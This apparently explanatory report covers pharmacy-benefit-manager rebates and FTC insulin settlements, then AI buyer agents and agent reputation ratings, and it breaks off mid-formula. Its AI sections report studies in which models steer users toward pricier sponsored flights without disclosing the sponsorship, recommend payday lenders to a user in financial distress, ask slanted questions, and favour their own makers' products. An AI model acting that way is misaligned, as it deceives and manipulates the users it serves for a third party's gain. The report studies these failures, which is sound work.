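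Olsen (2026), in *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case*, reported that the FTC paused its case against Optum Rx in June to consider a tentative settlement with the firm's parent company, UnitedHealth. In late October, the FTC's public record of the case, *In the Matter of Caremark Rx, LLC*, still listed the case as pending and showed settlements only with Express Scripts and Caremark.

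Some Democrats in Congress objected in an October 2026 report that the FTC had settled for too little, since the companies had paid no fines, given up no past profits and repaid no patients, according to NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026). The NCPA represents independent pharmacists, who compete with the PBMs' own pharmacies and would gain from stricter rules. If the allegations are true, the objection is accurate for patients who have already paid too much. The benefit to future patients depends more on how many plans adopt the new terms, which a fine would not have changed.

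### Passing rebates on to the plan

PBMs have long told critics that they pass nearly all rebates on to their clients, and other organisations' figures largely support this. The Government Accountability Office found that PBMs kept less than 1 per cent of the rebates they obtained in 2016 for drug plans under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research organisation, estimated that PBMs passed on 78 per cent of rebates to health plans in 2012 and 91 per cent in 2016.

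But a PBM can pass on every rebate and earn just as much from fees. If it gave the plan the whole $300 rebate for drug A and charged the manufacturer an administrative fee of 6 per cent of the list price, it would still receive $30, compared with only $10.80 from the same fee on drug B. The FTC's complaint described such fees, which rise with the list price, alongside the rebates that the PBMs allegedly kept. A PBM can therefore tell the truth about rebates and still leave out much of what a manufacturer pays it.

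The patient also gains nothing when the PBM passes on the full rebate. The patient still pays $100 for drug A, while the plan's cost falls from $130 to $100. Preferring A now saves the plan $44, up from $14 when the PBM kept a tenth of the rebate. A PBM that serves the plan better by passing on more of the rebate therefore gives the plan a stronger reason to prefer the drug that costs the patient more.

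### The law of February 2026

Congress changed how PBMs are paid in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which the president signed on 3 February. From 2028, PBMs in Medicare's drug programme may earn only flat service fees that do not depend on a drug's price or rebate, and any rebates must go to the plan. For employers' plans, the law requires PBMs to hand over all the rebates, fees and other payments they receive from manufacturers. This requirement takes effect 30 months after the law passed, which means 2029 for most employers.

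The law and the FTC's settlements address different conflicts, as the two drugs show:

| Arrangement | Patient pays for A / B | Plan pays for A / B | Who prefers A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBM keeps 10% of the rebate, patient pays 20% of list price | $100 / $36 | $130 / $144 | Plan and PBM |
| Plan gets the whole rebate, patient pays 20% of list price | $100 / $36 | $100 / $144 | Plan |
| Plan gets the whole rebate, patient pays 20% of net price | $40 / $36 | $160 / $144 | Nobody |

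*The last two rows leave out the PBM's flat fee, which is the same for both drugs.*

The law moves Medicare plans from the first row to the second. This removes the PBM's own reason to prefer drug A, but a PBM that does what the plan wants will still choose drug A. Moving them to the third row requires changing what the patient pays, which the settlements' standard contracts are meant to do. Once the patient pays a share of the net price, the plan and the patient both do better with drug B.

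If the same company owns the insurer and the PBM, as with the three largest PBMs, switching to the flat pay in the second row may change very little. The company gains $44 from drug A in both rows. In the first row, $30 goes to its PBM and $14 to its insurer, while in the second the insurer receives it all. Flat pay can align an independent PBM's interests with its client's, but it cannot change the incentives of a group that collects the money either way. Competition may force the insurer to spend its gain on lower premiums, which helps members in general more than the patient who needs the drug.

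Medicare limits how much patients can lose from this. Since 2023 they have paid no more than $35 a month for insulin, and Medicare also caps their yearly drug spending, at $2,100 in 2026. A patient below the cap who pays a percentage of the list price would still pay more for drug A. Many people with private insurance have less protection.

### Whether premiums will rise

PBMs also argue that limits on how they earn money will raise premiums. The American Action Forum similarly warned, about the insulin case, that redesigning the PBM business without considering incentives may not lower drug costs or premiums. The argument is that a PBM has more reason to bargain hard for a large rebate if it keeps a share than if it is paid a flat fee.

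This concern is reasonable in principle. If the PBM replaced its $30 with a flat fee of $30, the plan's total cost for drug A would stay at $130 only as long as the rebate stayed at $300. If the PBM bargained less hard and got only $250, the plan would pay another $50. The plan could limit its losses from weaker bargaining by switching to drug B, but for a drug without a good alternative, it would have to pay the extra amount.

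But the argument is hard to reconcile with the PBMs' other defence. If they were already passing on more than 99 per cent of Medicare rebates in 2016, the share they kept can hardly be what made them bargain. They may bargain because plans compare rebates when they choose a PBM, and the new law does not change that. Or they may bargain because manufacturers also pay them fees linked to list prices. In that case the law does remove a motive for bargaining, but the same fees gave PBMs a reason to prefer high list prices, as the critics say.

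Premiums are more likely to rise when patients get the benefit of rebates at the counter. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a proposed rule to pass rebates to Medicare patients this way would add $177 billion to federal spending over ten years, largely because premiums would rise and the government pays most of them. The 2026 law leaves the rebates with the plan, so the estimate doesn't apply to it, although commentators sometimes cite the figure against PBM reform in general. The estimate is more relevant to the settlements' standard contracts, which lower patients' payments, but most of those contracts will cover people with private insurance rather than Medicare.

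In the example, the premium increase is small compared with what the patient saves. Moving from drug A under the old arrangement to drug B costs the plan $14 per prescription and saves the patient $64. If one member in a hundred needs the drug, each member's premium rises by 14 cents for every prescription filled. The increase would be larger if the plan stayed with drug A and based the patient's payment on the net price. The plan would then pay $60 more and the patient $60 less, so the change would only move money from the other members to the one who is ill. People can disagree about whether it is fair for insurance to do this, but the patient and the plan together save $50 by choosing drug B either way.

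## AI buyer agents: sponsors, instructions and built-in preferences

A pharmacy benefit manager that prefers an expensive drug may keep part of the rebate. An AI buyer agent does not itself benefit from payments, but it may still favour a seller as if it had been paid to. The company that deploys the agent can instruct it to favour a sponsor, and the shops and databases it searches can include paid items in their results. Training can also give a model preferences that its user never expressed, such as favouring whatever appears at the top of a page.

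Sponsors, instructions and built-in preferences can all lead to the same purchase. An agent that pays $450 for an item on sale elsewhere at $425 may be following an instruction, relying on a paid listing or picking the first result, and the user sees only the purchase. The cause matters for preventing a repeat, because a company can delete an instruction quickly, but a habit from training affects every product built on the model.

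### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as booking assistants in a simulated travel agency. The user wanted a flight on a fixed route and date. The assistant could recommend a cheap flight or one that cost nearly twice as much, from an airline that paid the agency a commission. The system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, suggested giving priority to sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so bias toward particular airlines could not explain the results.

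Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight whose airline was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and on average the models failed to mention the sponsorship in 65 per cent of those cases. Results for five of the newer models show how much they differed:

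| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

*The second column covers cases where the model brought up a sponsored flight unasked. Its ranges cover richer and poorer users and different reasoning settings.*

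Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed a sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed sponsorships most often and recommended the expensive flight most often. It also described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for in over 90 per cent of cases, compared with at most 4 per cent for Claude. The researchers found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers in any model's answers.

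The models recommended the expensive flight to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. An extra $300 matters less to a rich traveller, so this may reflect some concern for users. To measure that concern, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1 to 20 per cent. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

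log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a + b × (cheap fare − sponsored fare)/wealth + g × commission rate × sponsored fare

Log-odds are another way to write a probability, with zero meaning 50 per cent. The constant a is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, b is the weight on the user's extra cost, and g is the weight on the company's commission. The weights b and g resemble the purchasing officer's weights on clean wards and a quiet week, but they have been estimated. For Gemini 3 Pro, b was 2.57 and g was 0.01.

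Most of the models often recommended the sponsor and responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. For many of them, naming a sponsor in the prompt seems to have been enough, whereas an estate agent steers buyers toward homes that pay the agent more. However, Wu and colleagues point out that a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time can hardly do so more often when the commission rises.

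On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 21 per cent of the time when users could afford only the cheap one, and 32 per cent of the time when users could afford neither.

The researchers also tested instructions to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models shifted their recommendations as instructed, though often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Instructions from the user may work better. *A Thirty-Token User Prompt Defeats Sponsored Recommendations in Twelve LLMs* reports that a short user prompt cut sponsored recommendations from 53 per cent to zero, averaged across two OpenAI models.

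The role that a prompt assigns may also matter. In an experiment cited in Li (2026), *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied the party for whom a shopping agent acted. Their paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, concludes that the assigned role can itself produce a bias toward sponsors. Similarly, most models in the travel experiment recommended the sponsor more often when told to serve the company.

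The travel blog View from the Wing objects that the models in the travel experiment were only following instructions, and that the researchers treated the lowest fare as the user's best option. The researchers did write the instructions, so the results don't measure how often real travel companies write similar ones. A real traveller might also prefer the more expensive airline. But the models' responses to the same suggestion varied widely.

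Obedience also does not explain well why most models recommended payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote these lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a lender in at most 1 per cent of trials. The other nine did so at least 60 per cent of the time, although a careful reading of the instruction would have led them not to.

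### Questions that favour a sponsor

A company can also favour a sponsor by controlling what the agent asks. In Li's simulation, GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question about two products. A separate run of the model, which was not told who the sponsor was, then used the answer to choose a product.

In one example, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. Pair B scores 10 for comfort and pair A scores 4. Pair A is slightly cheaper and scores 9 against B's 4 on the quality this shopper cares about most. The agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper truthfully answers "comfort", and the agent picks B. On a scale that combines the shopper's priorities with the price, A is worth 0.760 to the shopper and B is worth 0.525.

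A sponsor's presence alone did not lead GPT-6 Sol to ask such questions. When Li told the model that the platform would gain from the sale of one product but to remain helpful, in 39 of 40 cases it asked about both qualities that set the products apart. None of the final choices changed.

Li then told the agent to ask about the sponsored product's best quality but not the rival's. The agent went from choosing the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases to choosing it in 70 per cent. The shopper got a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none. The agent still chose the sponsored product in all 16 cases where that product was best.

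An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. When prompted separately, it detected that the questions had left out an important tradeoff. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had respected the shopper's answers would have missed the omission.

The mild incentive had no effect in Li's simulation, whereas a mild suggestion was enough for most models in the travel experiment. Any of three differences could explain this. GPT-6 Sol is newer than the models in the travel experiment. Li told it only that the platform would gain, whereas the travel models were asked to give sponsors priority. The final choice in Li's simulation also came from a run that had no information about sponsorship. Li's products all followed one template and the shoppers' preferences were invented, so the losses cannot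 be converted into money or satisfaction for real people.

### What persuasion does to real shoppers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how sponsorship affects human shoppers. In two preregistered trials, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as "sponsored", so shoppers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

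| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

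*The detection score is the average share of the books a person identified as promoted that really were. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.*

A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little more effect than the search page. Telling it to persuade had a much larger effect. The five models did not differ significantly. The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

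The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every case, but persuasion was more closely linked to how they described the alternatives. They added caveats to the other books or gave them short, flat descriptions, in effect giving the sponsor's rivals poor ratings. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the link may partly reflect the kinds of conversations in which they used them.

To test whether shoppers had ended up with books they valued less, Salvi and colleagues offered each person a choice between the book and $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. They conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, because people the chatbots had steered were as willing as anyone else to give up $1 to keep their book.

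This is the best evidence here that steering may do little harm, but the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. Compared with the search page, persuasion changed the choices of roughly 39 in 100 people. If it had made those people 10 percentage points less likely to keep their book, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about 4 points. With some 400 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of 6 or 7 points.

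The experiment also made a bad outcome unlikely. Each time the chatbot searched, it received the five books that best matched the request, with one of them chosen at random to be sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore about as suitable as the others, whereas the sponsored flights in the travel experiment cost nearly twice as much. Participants also had not read their books yet, so the experiment measured what they expected from them, and persuasion can raise expectations.

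When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Some people apparently valued the book less once they knew, although resentment at the deception could also explain the drop.

Shoppers may lose more when the agent can influence how much they spend. The competition-policy site ProMarket describes a chatbot that could offer black T-shirts under €15 but suggested spending a little more on one that would last. Users found the advice helpful and did not notice that it was pushing up their spending.

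### Paid items in an agent's tools

An agent with no instruction to favour anyone may still receive paid results from the tools it uses. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model call a tool, such as a shop's product search, and read the results. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for advertising on public MCP servers in November 2026. Of 101,363 servers they could access without a login, 579, or 0.57 per cent, showed evidence of ads. Of those 579, 226 returned ads in response to the researchers' test queries.

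The ads were poorly disclosed. Only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 carried an explicit sponsored label. The researchers also checked whether each ad named the advertiser, explained why it appeared, stated the commercial relationship and was set apart from ordinary results. In 42.2 per cent of the ads, they found neither a label nor any of these disclosures. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open them to identify what it was recommending.

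When a query expressed an intention to buy or asked for something more specific, many tools returned different ads than they had for a general query on the same subject, but the ads' labelling stayed the same.

Many of these ads may not have affected the results. Most were affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission if someone buys. An operator can add such a link to a product that the search would have returned anyway. Sponsored items are more likely to change what an agent sees, but the researchers could identify operators inserting them on only nine servers.

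The figure of 0.57 per cent does not measure the chance that an agent will see an ad while shopping, because it counts every server equally, and one popular shop may handle more purchases than thousands of obscure servers. Many MCP servers have nothing to do with shopping. The count also leaves out almost 160,000 servers that required a login, and a few test queries could not reveal every ad on the rest.

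A shopper can see a sponsored label on an ordinary web page, but an MCP label is text that the model reads and may leave out of its answer. The models in the travel experiment often didn't mention sponsorships, but their prompt favoured the sponsors. Nobody has measured how often an agent without such a prompt passes on a tool's label to the user.

In their CAVEAT tests, Li and colleagues gave agents the same shopping tasks in nine simulated marketplaces, with and without promotion. Agents from five model families bought the best product for the user 78.6 per cent of the time in neutral shops and 17.3 per cent of the time in shops with eight kinds of promotion. In a neutral general store, GPT-5.6-Sol on its low reasoning setting bought the best product every time. Its success rate fell to 63.3 per cent with sponsored placement alone and to 51.7 per cent with all eight kinds of promotion.

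The researchers then moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the page. Before the move, agents opened the product's own page in 45 of 60 trials but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 trials and bought it in 48. The placement therefore did more than help agents find the product.

Search results can also influence an agent even without formal ads. Agents often rely on web comparison articles, which may use persuasive techniques developed for human readers. Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 such techniques on seven models, including GPT-5.4, and found all seven vulnerable. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that invented selling points could lead capable models to choose a worse option.

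### Preferences that remain after training

Some of an AI buyer agent's preferences appear even when nobody gives it a commercial instruction. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES to measure these preferences in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They showed each agent eight real Amazon products in two rows of four and asked it to choose a good one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They tested the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

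Take a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The fitted results imply these changes:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% lower price | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
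| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

*The price and row figures are calculated from the study's estimates, with everything else held fixed.*

Users would want an agent to prefer lower prices and better ratings. Preferring the top row doesn't help users when positions are random, yet with two of the models, being in that row helped a seller about as much as halving the price. An "Overall Pick" badge might reflect real quality in an actual shop, so an agent can reasonably give it some weight. But the shop decides who gets the badge, so it can strongly influence agents without paying them.

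The sponsored tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, whereas sponsored placement in the CAVEAT shops made them much more likely to choose it. The two findings are compatible because advertisers pay for a good position, which comes with the tag. On the ACES estimates, when a product moves from the bottom row to the top and gains a sponsored tag, its chance of being chosen rises from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 11 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

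Without clear preferences from the user, it is hard to call any particular choice wrong. Allouah and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which the products were identical except that one was cheaper or had a better rating. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9 per cent of the time when the price difference was small. When one product was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 per cent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1 per cent. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes.

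Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change their behaviour, and the effect persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of a web page. A software update could change which position they favoured. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. A seller could therefore lose business after an update even if neither its product nor its rivals' products had changed.

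More reasoning seems to make AI buyer agents less sensitive to a product's position in a list. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. Position affected the models' final choice mainly when they used little reasoning. The models also looked at more products than people did and were less deterred from inspecting a product by its low place on the list. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list.

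If longer reasoning weakens an agent's preference for products at the top of the page, that preference seems to reflect a failure to compare products more than a stable bias toward that position. The agents that accepted the first proposal in Microsoft's simulated market may also have failed to compare their options. Users may still get agents that reason too little, because reasoning costs money and the company that deploys the agent usually decides how much to pay for.

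Even with more reasoning, a model can add priorities the user did not state. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol on its high reasoning setting in their large shop and changed only the order in which the user mentioned two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop. Of the products it inspected, the model bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 trials with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Its explanations described the first preference as more important to the user, although the user had not said so.

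Models can also favour familiar brands. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) studied skincare recommendations by GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. When the products were otherwise alike, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A familiar name may be a sensible guide when a shopper cannot judge quality in advance, but relying on it makes it hard for an equally good newcomer to get its first customers.

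Sellers can adapt to an agent's preferences, much as the cleaning firm could hire an account manager to please the purchasing officer. In the ACES shop, Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without changing the product or inventing features. The new description made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests, but some products gained more than 20 percentage points of market share. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the agent.

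### Models that recommend their own makers

An AI agent may also have to choose between AI products, including those of the company that trained it. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with scores on performance tests. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, equivalent to one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias.

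This is a small difference, and performance tests do not measure everything that makes a product suitable. Other experiments also suggest that the bias depends on the model and the setting. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that four widely used models strongly associated good qualities with their own names and companies. The effect disappeared when the models were tested through the programming interfaces developers build products with, apparently because the models often did not recognise themselves there. Shopping agents built with these interfaces may therefore show less of this bias than the same company's chatbot.

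*Value Leakage* (2026) tested newer models on a forecast instead of a purchase. The models read a social media post and estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 per cent higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its maker. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 per cent lower when the post tagged Google. Favouring the maker does not seem to be a general feature of these models, and these results give no evidence that any company deliberately trained its model to do so.

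### Advertising in deployed assistants

According to *A Thirty-Token User Prompt Defeats Sponsored Recommendations in Twelve LLMs*, Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT test reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

These ads are not evidence that either company tells its model to recommend sponsors. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT keeps ads separate from its answers and displays them underneath. An answer can be impartial even with an ad below it. In the e-book trials, putting sponsored books first without trying to persuade anyone had little effect on people's choices. But an agent that completes a purchase by itself may never show its user a page that separates the ad from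 the answer.

The count of MCP servers covered real services but didn't track what agents bought after reading the ads. Agents' choices were measured in the shopping and travel experiments, though in artificial settings and often with models that have since been replaced. To find out whether a deployed agent favours sponsors, an auditor would need the agent's instructions, the results its tools returned and a record of what it bought. The company that runs the agent holds most of that information.

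## Reputation scores built from AI agents' feedback

An AI buyer agent that pays for a service can also rate it, and other agents may use that rating to decide which service to hire. Suppose a woman moving to Madrid asks her agent to get a Spanish lease translated. The agent pays 40 cents to a translation service, itself an AI agent, and receives an English document three seconds later. The file opens and the price matches the quote, so the buyer agent rates the service 95 out of 100. Two months later, she discovers that the service mistranslated the clause about her deposit.

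The rating came from a real customer and described the sale accurately. But the agent wrote it before the end user knew the result, and nothing prompted anyone to change it afterwards.

Much of the public evidence on such ratings comes from ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October.

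### Who can rate, and what a record contains

Anyone with an Ethereum account can rate any registered agent, except the agent's owner or operators. The rater does not have to show that they bought anything. The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required the seller to authorise the buyer's feedback when accepting a task. That tied each rating to a job, but a seller could have avoided a rating by withholding its authorisation.

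Each record holds a number and up to two tags, which are free-text labels for what the number measures. It can also link to a file with comments or proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, but the withdrawn record stays visible. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists common tags, including these:

| Tag | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| starred | Quality | 87 out of 100 |
| reachable | Whether the service responds | 1, meaning yes |
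| uptime | Share of time the service is available | 99.77% |
| successRate | Share of requests that succeed | 89% |
| responseTime | Time taken to reply | 560 milliseconds |
| revenues | Total income so far | $560 |

Of these, only "starred" calls for an opinion. Software can log the rest without knowing what the customer wanted.

Separate tags let a reader who cares about quality ignore the other scores. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that scores 90 for quality and 40 for cost. But raters choose their own tags, and some are hard to interpret. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a record from February that gives an agent 100 for "privacy", with "scalable" as the second tag. The record's comment praises ERC-8004 as a well-designed standard but mentions no service the agent performed.

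### From records to a score

The registry stores ratings but does not publish an official score. A reader can ask it for the plain average of the ratings from chosen raters under a chosen tag, or use a score that some company has calculated. QuickNode, which runs a website for browsing registered agents, publishes its method in *Reputation formula (v1.3)*. On blockchains where nobody independently checks the agents' work, the formula is

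score = 0.588 × average rating + 0.235 × variety of raters + 0.176 × share of ratings not withdrawn

Each part runs from 0 to 100. Variety is the number of different accounts that left ratings, as a percentage of the number of ratings. It makes the score harder for a single account to push up, but it also counts against sellers whose customers come back. Suppose 20 customers each hire a translation agent twice, and their ratings average 90. Its variety is 50, and its score is 82. Another agent has 40 customers who each hire it once, and their ratings average 70. Its variety is 100, and its score is also 82, though most people choosing a translator would prefer the first agent.

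QuickNode's weights are public, so a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the score from the original records, though the new score can be no more reliable than those records.

### What the ratings measured

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains from the launch of ERC-8004 to 13 May 2026, 155,300 in all:

| Blockchain | Ratings | Raters | Agents rated | Ratings without evidence of a transaction |
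|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 1,559 | 98.7% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 4,310 | 100.0% |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 28,592 | 99.3% |

The most common tags differed between blockchains. On Ethereum they covered trust, quality, reachability and response time. Raters on BNB Smart Chain used tags such as "personality" and "knowledge", and those on Base mostly rated trust and risk. Among agents rated on more than one blockchain, scores on one did not correlate significantly with scores on another.

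The numbers were not on a common scale either. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. Scales also varied within a single tag. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5, apparently because some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100. If a seller had a quality rating of 87 out of 100, a review of 4 out of 5, a 1 for being reachable and $560 in revenue, the plain average would be a meaningless 163.

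An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required a score from 0 to 100, but the standard's designers later left the scale open so that developers could record many kinds of information. QuickNode now handles the mixed scales by using only certain tags and ignoring values outside the 0 to 100 range. This works for revenue but not entirely for response time, which is one of its accepted tags. If raters record milliseconds, as SATI's guide suggests, QuickNode's formula ignores a 560-millisecond reply. But it counts a 90-millisecond reply as a rating of 90 and a 20-millisecond reply as a rating of 20, so the slower service gets the better score.

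### Ratings with no purchase behind them

Xiong and colleagues found that only about 900 of the 155,300 ratings linked to a file that contained proof of payment or identified a task. Raters might have bought something without attaching proof, so the researchers also looked at payment histories on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of raters there had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service.

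Many of the rated agents may have had nothing to sell. When the study ended, about 15 per cent of the 50,985 agents on Base, or roughly 7,600, had a valid registration that listed a service. But 28,592 agents had ratings, so at least 20,000 rated agents had no such listing then.

Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 per cent of raters on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as probably coordinated, based on where the raters' funds came from. Removing the flagged raters would leave 87 per cent of rated agents on Base with no ratings, compared with 78 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 16 per cent on Ethereum.

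Researchers would have to remove forged ratings before they could measure whether buyer agents value the wrong things. About 7 per cent of the ratings on Base came from unflagged raters. If those ratings perfectly matched the quality that end users received, and the rest were unrelated to it but had the same average and spread, the correlation between all ratings and quality would be 0.07. If the unflagged raters instead shared the purchasing officer's preference for easy suppliers, so that their ratings correlated with quality at only 0.6, the overall correlation would be 0.04. In practice, nobody could tell these two cases apart, although the raters' values are very different.

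Researchers would also have to remove sincere ratings made without a purchase, because there is no end user's result to compare them with. But they may struggle to remove only the right records. A company that runs a thousand buyer agents would probably fund all their accounts, so a filter that looks for shared funding could discard genuine customers.

It is also unclear how many of the ratings came from AI agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that most feedback came from ordinary accounts and that registered agents rarely rated each other. A person, a simple script or an unregistered AI agent can control an ordinary account. SATI advises agents to submit ratings from the account named in their registration, which would let readers identify the agents, but the registry does not require it.

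Tying every rating to a payment would solve only part of the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed AgentValve system, each payment temporarily uses up some of the trust that connects the buyer to the seller. Positive or neutral feedback restores that trust, while negative feedback makes the loss permanent. This limits how much honest buyers can lose to fraudulent sellers. But the buyer agent still decides what deserves negative feedback, and the agent that bought the lease translation would have reported a success.

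### Scores from completion, failure and delay

Operating data avoid some of these problems. SATI suggests that trusted companies test agents regularly, perhaps once a week, and publish the agents' uptime, success rate and response time. These measures have clear units, and other companies can repeat the tests. The figures are useful to everyone up to a point, since no customer can use a service that is offline.

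Whoever designs such a score has to decide what counts as success. Imagine that two translation agents each receive 100 leases:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Translations returned | 100 | 90 |
| Requests declined because the scan was illegible | 0 | 10 |
| Average time | 3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Translations without a serious error | 70 | 88 |

*Illustrative figures.*

X scores better on completion, failures and delay, but Y gives 18 more people a translation they can rely on. Y turned away ten people, who know they need a better scan. The 30 people with bad translations from X probably don't know that anything is wrong. If the operator of the score counted justified refusals as successes, X and Y would tie on completion, but X would still score higher on speed, which hardly matters to someone about to sign a one-year lease.

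The operator's view of quality can also affect a score through the number of records each source posts. Suppose a monitoring company posts 20 uptime figures of 99.8 for an agent, and five customers each rate its quality at 40. QuickNode's published formula averages the individual records, so the agent's average is about 88, even though every customer was unhappy.

Revenue seems closer to a customer's own judgment, and SATI recommends it as a sign that people really use an agent. But revenue also depends on how buyers choose. In Microsoft's simulated market, for example, buyer agents preferred fast replies.

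*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that tests agents' claims about their abilities and links their reputations to records of their work. This would expose an agent that claims it can translate but cannot. The tests check whether stated conditions hold, so the result depends on who states them. An automatic test can easily confirm that the output is in English, but it can't easily confirm that the tenant can rely on the deposit clause.

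Economic models of these markets can miss this problem. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study when a good reputation is valuable enough to keep a seller honest if it could cheat and start again under a new name. In their model, better service always earns better feedback, and

new reputation = (1 − λ) × old reputation + λ × latest feedback

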